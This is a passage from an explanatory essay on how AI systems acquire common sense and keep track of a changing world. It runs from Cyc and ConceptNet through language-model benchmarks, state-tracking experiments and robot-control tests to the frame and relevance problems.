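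Cyc has had few outside tests. In 2003 a company owned by Microsoft cofounder Paul Allen paid three teams to encode part of a chemistry textbook and answer new exam questions. Cycorp, the company Lenat had formed to continue the project, came last. The test covered chemistry, though, and Cyc's strength was supposed to be common sense. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who were sympathetic to symbolic AI, complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc and that an outsider could hardly tell what it had achieved. Pedro Domingos, a machine learning researcher, called Cyc the most notorious failure in the history of AI.

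Lenat argued that there was no easier way than entering the knowledge by hand, because people learn at the fringe of what they already know and a program that starts with nothing can't start learning. He dismissed attempts to skip this step as looking for a free lunch. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc had little influence partly because it was a closed system. That may explain why others didn't build on it, but Cycorp had full access to Cyc and still didn't reach its own goal of having it learn by reading.

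### Asking the public

A cheaper way to collect common sense is to ask for it. In 2000 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened a website called Open Mind Common Sense, where volunteers typed plain English sentences or filled in blanks, such as "a cup is used for ____". By 2004 about 14,000 people had contributed some 700,000 sentences. A program called ConceptNet turned these into 1.6 million links between words and phrases:

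```
cup    UsedFor      drinking
spoon  AtLocation   kitchen
paint  HasProperty  wet
```

This was far quicker than Cyc, but a link contains much less than a CycL rule. A link from "spoon" to "cup" can record that the two often go together, but not that a particular spoon moves when the cup it is in moves, because that rule needs variables for the spoon, the cup and the place. The third link above is also false of most paint most of the time. ConceptNet worked well for guessing the topic of a text, but less well for predicting what would happen next. Later versions added dictionaries and part of OpenCyc, and by 2017 the network had 21 million links.

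### What language models picked up from text

Lenat's central argument for entering common sense by hand was that people don't write down what everyone knows. He and Marcus applied this argument to language models in 2023. According to VentureBeat's *How LLMs could benefit from a decades' long symbolic AI project*, they argued that a model trained on what people write would learn to imitate language without reasoning soundly about the world.

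People rarely write down common-sense facts, but the conclusion that models can't learn them from text turned out to be too strong. Hardly anyone writes that a cup's contents move with it, but many people write that somebody carried a cup of coffee to the porch and drank it there, and very few write that the coffee stayed in the kitchen. A model trained to predict the next word does better if its predictions follow the rule about cups. It can learn a fact from billions of sentences that assume it about as well as from one that states it.

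An early test of common sense was working out what a pronoun refers to. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" means the demonstrators. Lenat wrote in 1995 that statistics and word frequencies do not settle such questions. In 2012 Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed a set of these questions, called Winograd schemas, as a test of machine intelligence. Researchers built larger tests as models improved. The figures below are percentages of correct answers.

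| Test | Early result | Later result | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | 58 (2016 contest) | 90 (2019) | 92 |
| WinoGrande, a larger set | 79 (2019) | 88 (GPT-4, 2023) | 94 |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a scene continues | 47 (2019) | 95 (GPT-4, 2023) | 96 |
| SimpleBench, everyday trick questions | 42 (2024) | 76 (Gemini 3 Pro, 2025) | 84 |

Models have gone through several generations since the last row of the table. Some of the early gains were less impressive than they look, because the questions contained accidental clues, and published questions can end up in training data. Even so, no one typed in rules about police and demonstrators, and on this evidence Lenat was wrong about what statistics could do. Training a leading model came to cost as much as the whole of Cyc, but one round of training covered far more topics.

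The mistakes Lenat and Marcus collected have aged in the same way. In 2023 they got a response from ChatGPT that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, and then another that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. The error is strange because the model had just produced the fact that settles the question.

### Having a fact and using it

A question that spread online in February 2026 produced the same kind of failure in much newer models. You want to wash your car, and the car wash is 50 meters away. Should you walk or drive? The software company Opper put this to 53 models, and 42 recommended walking. When it asked each model ten times, only five were right every time. Some people get it wrong too. In a survey of about 10,000 people, roughly 72% chose driving.

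These models very likely had the fact that a car has to be at the car wash to get washed, but they did not use it. The question mentions a short distance and a choice between walking and driving, and in most texts those details lead to advice about exercise and fuel. Dennett's robot R1 failed in the same way, since it had stored the fact that the bomb was on the wagon but did not use it.

Writing down more facts does little for this kind of error. A database with the rule "to wash a car at a car wash, bring the car" would help only if the system retrieved it, and a short distance to the car wash is not an obvious reason to look it up. Letting a model write out its reasoning before it answers does seem to help, because a plan with the steps "arrive" and "wash the car" makes the missing car easier to notice.

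Some models already answered the question correctly in February, so it was never beyond the technology. A correct answer from a newer model is weak evidence because the question and its solution are widely available online. A better check would be an unfamiliar question with the same structure, such as whether to leave the dog at home on a hot day while you walk to the vet for its vaccination.

### Combining the two

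Lenat and Marcus wanted to combine symbolic AI with language models. Lenat was dying when they finished their paper, which Marcus describes in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023* as, among other things, a plea for reconciliation between the two approaches. The approaches have complementary strengths. Cyc can turn its logic into stilted but readable English, while language models are good at turning English into logic, a step that had slowed Cyc for decades.

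In their proposal, a language model would translate English into logic and suggest new rules for people to check. Cyc would supply long chains of reasoning, reject answers that contradict its contents, and generate true sentences for the model to train on. Each could also check the other, since there is reason to doubt both a model's answer that no logical argument supports and a logical conclusion that resembles nothing anyone has written.

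In 2021 Peter West and colleagues had the language model GPT-3 write 6.5 million commonsense statements about everyday events. Human judges accepted a smaller share of these than of a similar collection written by people. But after a second model filtered out the doubtful statements, the judges accepted 96% of the remaining 2.5 million, compared with 87% of the human collection. A few years earlier, statements of that quality had to be entered by hand.

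Others have kept the plan but dropped Cyc. The 2025 paper *Building Trustworthy AI* objects that Cyc is proprietary and complex, and proposes a single reasoner based on answer set programming, the method behind the Space Shuttle program. The reasoner works back from a question to the facts, so it can justify each answer. The paper describes several applications, including a chatbot. One reasoner is much simpler than Cyc's 1,100, but a person or a language model still has to supply the rules. The household robots that Xiao and colleagues describe similarly divide the work between a language model and a planner.

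The weak point in all these designs is the translation from language into logic. Suppose someone tells a robot to bring "the red box", and the language model translates this as `Box3` when the speaker meant `Box2`. The logic will produce a valid plan to fetch the wrong box, along with a complete explanation. Auditing the reasoning won't reveal the mistake, because it was made in the translation.

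Combining language models with symbolic programs has worked best in mathematics, where the models write proofs and a small program checks every step. Mathematics has few axioms, mathematicians agree on them, and one bad step makes a proof wrong. Household knowledge has no such standard. A checker would have to accept that a parent watching a child's first step is probably smiling, then withdraw that conclusion if the step turned out to be toward an open staircase.

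## Do learned models keep up with a changing world?

A language model can usually supply the commonsense rules that Cyc's staff typed in by hand, such as the rule that coffee moves with its cup. But a rule about cups doesn't give the location of any particular cup. If you type McCarthy and Hayes's telephone story into a current model, it will very likely answer that P still has the telephone after looking up the number, though nobody has given it a frame axiom. Giving the right answer is harder after fifty changes, or after a change that nobody mentioned.

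### Weights, text and files

A language model's information about the current state of the world can be stored in three places. The first is its weights, which are set during training and then stay fixed. The second is its context, the text it receives before it produces its next word, including the conversation so far and any documents. The third is a file outside the model, which the surrounding software saves and later copies back into the context.

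| Where the account is | Example | How it goes stale | How to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The name of a city's mayor | The city elects a new mayor after training | Train again, or put newer text in the context |
| Context | "Box 2 is in the clock room", a thousand words back | Somebody moves the box, and a later sentence may or may not mention it | Add a newer sentence |
| File | `box 2: clock room` in a robot's notes | Somebody moves the box | Rewrite the entry |

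The weights are the hardest to correct, because they contain no entry for the mayor. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues showed that they could change a single fact, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, by adjusting the weights in one layer of a network. But Roi Cohen and colleagues found in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) that such edits often failed to update other facts that followed from the change. If an edit gives a man a new sister, the model should also change its answer about how many children his mother has. This is the ramification problem again. Putting the new fact in the context worked better than any of the editing methods they tried.

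When STRIPS moves a box, its delete list removes the old location. In a context, the old sentence stays alongside the new one, and the network has to work out which describes the present. The later sentence is usually the right one, but a sentence such as "before that, the box was in the study" may come last and describe the earliest time. Because the old sentences remain, the model can also answer questions about where the box was on Monday. If the text grows too long, however, the software has to drop or summarize the oldest part, which may contain the only sentence about box 2.

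A file of notes written by a network is itself a symbolic world model, so it can contain outdated facts and mistaken references like any other, whatever the network's internal structure.

Outdated information matters less when it can be checked quickly. A language model that works on computer code can reread a file in a fraction of a second, and some coding tools reject an edit if the file has changed since the model last read it. This is close to Brooks's advice to use the world as its own model. Checking takes longer for a robot that has to go down to the basement to see whether box 2 is still there.

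### Following the cups

Suppose that nothing changes without a mention in the text. The model still has to work out the current state from a list of changes, and early models were bad at this. Yoneda, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Statler*, had GPT-3 play a shell game in which a ball starts under one of three cups and the player follows it through a series of random swaps. They gave the model 30 worked examples and repeated the test 100 times for each number of swaps. In one version the model read all the swaps and then gave the final position. In another it wrote down the ball's position after each swap:

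```
start:            ball under cup 1
swap 1 and 2:     ball under cup 2
swap 0 and 2:     ball under cup 0
```

Writing the position down made the model much more accurate, and its lead grew with the number of swaps.

The reason lies partly in how these networks work. Nearly all language models are transformers, which pass a text through a fixed number of layers (GPT-3 has 96). In each layer, the network computes a new list of numbers for every word at once, using the lists for the words before it. If it followed one swap per layer, it would run out of layers after 96 swaps. A quicker method is to combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. For $n$ swaps this takes

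$$\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$$

rounds, or only 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps.

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained transformers on shuffling problems and found that some learned something close to this method. Others began by tracking only whether the arrangement was odd or even. Every swap turns an even arrangement into an odd one or the reverse, so this shortcut rules out half of the possible arrangements, leaving 60 of 120 with five cups.

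Even with the best method, the number of rounds needed grows with the number of swaps, but the number of layers is fixed. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) explain that if a standard conjecture in complexity theory is right, no transformer can track five or more objects through arbitrarily long shuffles in a single pass. They also prove a similar limit for state-space models, a rival design that reads text word by word and appears to carry a state along.

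This limit doesn't explain GPT-3's trouble with the shell game. With three or four cups, a network can use a shortcut that needs no more layers as the list of swaps gets longer, so GPT-3 could in principle have followed the ball but had not learned to do so reliably. The limit also doesn't apply to a model that writes down its intermediate steps, because each line it writes becomes input for the next calculation. Many newer models write at length before they answer, so GPT-3's results are a poor guide to them.

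Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster (2023) ran a test closer to ordinary text in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*. The model read a description of what several boxes contained, followed by sentences in which somebody moved, added or removed things, and then had to give the final contents of a box. GPT-3 tended to repeat the original contents, even though the text included the sentence that made them out of date. The GPT-3.5 models, which had also trained on computer code, did much better. It seems plausible that the code helped, because the values of variables in a program often change from line to line.

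### Is there a map inside?

A network might also follow changes without writing anything down, if training had built something like a map or a board into its internal numbers. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) looked for one in a transformer they had trained on millions of games of Othello, a board game played with black and white discs. The network received only lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board, but it almost always produced legal moves.

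The researchers then trained a second, smaller network, called a probe, to work out the contents of all 64 squares from the first network's internal numbers. The probe got fewer than 2% of the squares wrong. That alone doesn't prove much, because a probe can pick up information that the network never uses. So they altered the internal numbers until the probe read a black disc as white, and the network's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board. This is strong evidence that the network had an internal board and used it. Othello is an easy case, though, because the board changes only when a player moves, and the list of moves is complete.

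The results for a city were worse, although the models had learned it by the usual standard of prediction. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The transformers produced legal turns nearly every time and found working routes between places they had not seen paired before.

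Vafa and colleagues applied a stricter standard. If two taxi routes end at the same intersection, the same turns should be possible from there. The networks often failed this test. When the researchers reconstructed the street map that a network's routes implied, it contained streets that don't exist, including some that would have had to pass over others.

Such a map can still give good directions until something unexpected happens. The researchers forced occasional detours by replacing 1% of a network's turns with other legal turns. In a network trained on the shortest routes, the share of valid rides fell from nearly all to about two-thirds. Networks trained on random wandering did far better, presumably because their training had included the unusual positions that detours lead to. Shakey, with its hand-typed list of doors, could replan around a blocked one because its record of the other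 doors didn't depend on the route it had taken.

A model can also learn a map without further training, by reading about a place in its context. *Embodied Spatial Intelligence* (Fang, 2024) describes a test with 53 mazes from text adventure games such as Zork. The model reads a walkthrough, then answers questions about where a series of moves leads or how to get from one place to another. Some questions need a path that isn't in the walkthrough, such as the way back along a corridor that it covers in only one direction. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 but still often failed.

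These experiments tested particular networks, most of them small, and the newest models may well have better maps. Even if they do, the taxi study shows that a high score on ordinary routes is poor evidence of what a network will do after a detour, so tests have to include detours.

### A written state for a robot arm

A robot's software can make a model write the state down, if doing so helps the model track changes better. Yoneda and colleagues built Statler, a system that uses a language model in two roles. As the "reader", the model takes a person's request and the current written state, and produces code for the robot. As the "writer", it takes the same inputs and produces an updated state.

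In one task, some blocks are dirty, but the dirt is invisible to the robot. A clean block becomes dirty if it touches a dirty one, and a disinfector on the table cleans any block placed in it. Suppose the person asks the robot to put the cyan block on the yellow block:

```
before:   cyan block: dirty     yellow block: clean
after:    cyan block: dirty     yellow block: dirty
          cyan block is on yellow block
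```

The request doesn't mention dirt, so the writer has to infer this indirect effect from a few examples in its instructions. A designer in the 1990s would have needed a causal law for it.

Yoneda and colleagues compared Statler with Code-as-Policies, in which the model plans from the raw history of earlier requests and actions. Each simulated task had 20 episodes of 5 to 16 requests, and an episode counted as a success only if the robot handled every request. The middle columns count only requests that depended on earlier events, up to the first failure in each episode.

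| Task | Past-dependent requests, raw history | Past-dependent requests, written state | Episodes, raw history | Episodes, written state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 9 of 29 | 48 of 58 | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Disinfecting blocks | 1 of 20 | 15 of 23 | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Comparing weights | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

Both methods were nearly perfect on requests that didn't depend on the past. The raw history contained the information the model needed, so the difference came from having to reconstruct the state at each request. A third method had the model reconstruct the state explicitly by working through every earlier action each time. It completed 25% of the stacking episodes and 30% of the weight episodes, but none of the disinfecting ones, where the reasoning often overflowed the context. Logicians using the situation calculus had faced the same choice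 between reasoning back through a growing history and updating a stored state after each action.

The researchers deliberately chose requests that were hard for language models, so the gap would be narrower in ordinary use. On a real robot arm, Statler completed four of ten episodes and Code-as-Policies completed two, but ten episodes are too few to tell which is better.

Statler sometimes labeled a block clean or dirty when nobody had described it as either. It also sometimes marked a block as dirty when another block landed on it, even a clean one.

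The design has a further weakness, which would matter more in a house than on a table. The writer writes out the whole state after every action, including everything that hasn't changed. With 20 entries and 50 actions, it copies an entry about 1,000 times. If each copy is right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

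A language model that rewrites a whole file of facts about the world has to copy the unchanged ones, much as theorem provers had to carry them forward with frame axioms. A designer can avoid most of this copying by having the model list only the changes and letting an ordinary program edit the file. STRIPS also worked from lists of facts to add and delete, though here a language model writes the lists. In both cases, a change missing from the lists is also missing from the updated facts.

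Statler's writer also updates the state from the request, without checking the table. If the gripper drops the cyan block on the way, the state will still list it as on top of the yellow one. A camera could catch this mistake if the software compared its pictures with the state, but it couldn't catch a mistake about invisible dirt.

### One action at a time

Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, tested a similar method on text problems from planning research. A language model first extracts the initial state, the list of actions and the question. It then receives one action at a time, along with the current state and a plain-English description of what each action requires and does. It checks whether the action is possible and writes out the new state. After the last action, it compares the question with the final state. The method uses no logical solver.

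On short problems about stacking blocks, with at most five actions, GPT-4o scored between 89% and 97% when it answered directly, and 100% with ProRAC. Another set of problems had up to 19 actions, and there the results varied much more. This selection shows the range:

| Problem | Model | Direct answer | ProRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of actions in Mystery, a disguised transport puzzle | GPT-4o | 46% | 91% |
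| Effects of actions on satellites | DeepSeek-V3 | 71% | 100% |
| Effects of actions in a depot | GPT-4o-mini | 58% | 44% |
| Full state of a robot visiting places | GPT-4o | 80% | 53% |

ProRAC helped the two stronger models in most cases and often hurt the weakest. An error in one step carries over to all the later ones, so a model that makes many small errors may do better answering in one go. In the last row, the initial state lists every connection between places, and Wu and Liu suspect that the model lost track of the relevant facts in so much text. That row probably covers only about 15 questions, judging by the percentages. Wu and Liu also corrected mistakes in the benchmark's answers that they found while inspecting their results, so their scores aren't directly comparable with other people's.

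Wu and Liu sorted the remaining errors and linked them to three old problems:

- Sometimes an object that had nothing to do with the action changed in the new state, or an object that should have changed didn't. They connect this with the frame problem.
- When an action lifted one block off another, the model recorded that the lifted block had nothing on it but overlooked that the same was now true of the lower block. They connect this with the ramification problem.
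- The model ignored stated conditions for an action or added conditions of its own, and so rejected actions that were possible. They connect this with the qualification problem.

The symptoms are similar, but the causes are different. In 1969 a theorem prover could not conclude that P still had the telephone because a premise was missing, and a faster prover would not have helped. Wu and Liu gave their models the conditions and effects of every action. The usual description of the blocks world lists uncovering the lower block as a direct effect. The models made mistakes in applying the description, and a more capable model can make fewer of them without any change to it. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. The experiment is better evidence that updating a state one step at a time can help a model that is good enough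 at each step.

### Language models in charge of robots

The newest models have had their most demanding tests in robots, and until recently they did badly. *Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models* (2025) quotes the designers of PARTNR, a benchmark of shared household tasks, who reported "failures in task tracking and recovery from errors". Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, and did better when they supervised a controller trained for that purpose.

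Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that in the autumn of 2026 general language models held the top two places in its ranking of robot control systems, ahead of every system designed for robots. Across five benchmarks, the best system succeeded in at least four out of five attempts on 43% of the tasks, up from 25% three months earlier, but most tasks on real robots remained unsolved.

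Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models control a simulated humanoid with a camera in its head and three-fingered hands. The ten tasks include carrying a box to a shelf, watering plants and adding a number to the one already on an abacus. For each task, the model practices in five different scenes and keeps only the notes and code it has written. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes, starting each with the same copy of those files.

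The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra succeeded every time on the toy piano, the abacus and a conveyor belt, where the robot must fit a part onto a cart as it arrives. But all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no attempt at the laundry ended with anything in the washing machine.

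The notes are the most relevant part of this test. The room, lighting and layout change between practice and evaluation, so a note that the table is two meters ahead will be wrong, while a note about how to let go of a box will probably still apply. A model does well only if it limits its notes to what will still apply or checks them against what the camera shows. The abacus also requires it to read the current number before changing it.

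But the world in these scenes changes mostly because of what the robot does. Nobody removes the box while the robot is facing the shelf, and no model has to rely on its notes about one house for a month. The score also measures dexterity along with the ability to keep track of changes. Getting a shirt into a washing machine is hard even for a robot with a perfect record of where the shirt is.

The robotics company XDOF tests models on real two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a report in Chinese, GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate was 41.2%, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. It also got better at finding a marker pen hidden behind something, which requires a robot to act on more than it can currently see. This task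 is easier when the pen stays put than when somebody has moved it since the robot last looked.

A car factory is more orderly. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, announced a new Google DeepMind model for controlling robots. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, humanoid robots picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports a success rate of 96%. One model tracked the overall workflow, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. Shakey's software divided the work between PLANEX and the action routines in roughly the same way, though both parts are now learned.

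To keep track of the workflow, the robot must register which brackets are in place and which comes next, so the trial is some evidence of state tracking in real work. It is hard to say how much, because Google DeepMind didn't disclose the number of trials, their length or the speed of the line. If 96% is the rate for one bracket, and errors are independent, the robot would fill a container of ten correctly only 66% of the time. The result is much better if 96% is the rate for a whole container. The order of the parts also comes from the factory's records, which people and other software keep accurate.

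Recognizing when a step is finished is a separate skill. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* gives the example of knowing when to stop pouring coffee. The model identified such moments with 91.3% accuracy and an average timing error of 0.96 seconds. If the coffee flows at 30 milliliters a second, that error amounts to about 29 milliliters, which matters little in a jug but could make a full cup overflow.

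Delay makes a model's information stale, which was not a concern when models only handled text. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on language models that operate robots, lists the long pauses between commands among their main limitations. If a model takes ten seconds to choose its next command, the picture it is working from is ten seconds old by then, and a person walking past at 1.4 meters a second has moved 14 meters. So a robot run by a language model still needs something like Brooks's lowest layer, which reacts to the person without consulting any description of the room.

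### Dissolved or moved?

Unlike Dennett's robots, none of these robots had to search a large store of beliefs for the few that mattered. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) tries to test this ability directly. The model plays a city guide and receives ten facts, including that children are playing in the square, an apartment building may collapse at any moment, trains are running late, and a mall is giving away ice cream. A visitor wants to go to the library, and the model has to sort the facts that affect the route from those it can ignore. Then the path near the café closes, and the visitor also wants to take a train to a museum afterwards, so the late trains become relevant.

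Oka gave this task to 13 models or model versions, five times each, without examples. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6 points out of 60, GPT-4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The best small open models scored about 28, and several scored close to zero. Oka concludes that some models may be acquiring the capacities they need to give meaningful and stable responses to these problems.

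The change of plan is a good test, but the scores are weak evidence. GPT-4o graded all the answers, including its own. The model gets no map, so no route can be checked. Most importantly, ten facts are few enough to consider one by one. Dennett's R1D1 ran out of time because it had to check thousands of implications. Here somebody had already shortened the list, much as Brooks's researcher did with the chair and the bananas.

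Oka also tested the models on the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols get their meaning from contact with the world. The models had to write about a "kluben", an imaginary object that is warm, soft and elastic and absorbs light. They scored even higher on this test, and o3 got 56.6. But because klubens don't exist, the test couldn't check whether a model would attach the word to the wrong object, which is the failure that matters for a robot with two red boxes in front of it.

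There is a better argument that learning dissolves the relevance problem, and it rests on how transformers use their context. For each word $i$, the network computes a list of numbers $q_i$, called a query, and for each word $j$ up to and including $i$, a list $k_j$, called a key. The weight that word $j$ gets when the network processes word $i$ is

$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})}$$

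where $d$ is the length of the lists. Words whose keys match the query get most of the weight. Training adjusts how the network computes the queries and keys, so that the words that help with prediction tend to match. If a text mentions that the bomb is on the wagon, and a thousand words later somebody asks for the wagon, the earlier sentence can get a large weight without any rule about bombs.

This removes a premise of Fodor's argument, that consulting everything takes too long. In a context of 100,000 words, each new word requires 100,000 such comparisons in every part of the network that makes them, and a modern chip does these almost instantly. R2D1 failed because it had to deduce each implication before ignoring it, and the network doesn't have to do that. Dreyfus's regress of rules also never starts, because nobody writes rules for recognizing a context. On this view, the relevance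 problem came from trying to write by hand something that has to be learned.

Those who think the problem has only moved can point to the limit on how much a model can read at once. A robot that records one observation a second collects over 31 million in a year, far more than it can reread before each action, so something has to select which ones to load. If the software looks up `Box2`, it won't find the entry about the neighbor who works nights. A language model can propose its own searches, such as whether anyone nearby is asleep, which answers the objection that a search engine needs a person to choose the words. But it may not search for facts about the neighbors when the request mentions only a box, and the models that recommended walking to the car wash missed something much more obvious.

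What a model learns about relevance also depends on the cases its training covers. The taxi networks trained on shortest routes learned which turns mattered on those routes but little else, as detours showed. Dietrich and Fields's point that any shortcut can miss something applies here too, although a shortcut learned from billions of examples will miss much less than one a designer thought up quickly.

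On balance, the first side has the stronger argument about relevance within a context. Fodor expected computers to fail at judging relevance, and they now do it routinely, if not perfectly. The second side is right about larger stores, where the problem is smaller than it was but recognizably the same. Neither argument applies to stale facts. If the cleaner takes box 2 to the basement and no camera or sentence records it, even a robot that judges relevance perfectly will consult a note that is false.

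Learning can still help there, because facts go stale at different rates. The law of inertia assumes that a mug and a wall both stay as they are until something changes them, and the cap on a robot's occupancy grid makes the robot forget both at the same rate. A language model trained on enough text about kitchens can estimate that a mug left on the counter yesterday morning has probably moved and that the counter hasn't. A robot could use such estimates to decide which stored facts to check first and how far to detour to check them.
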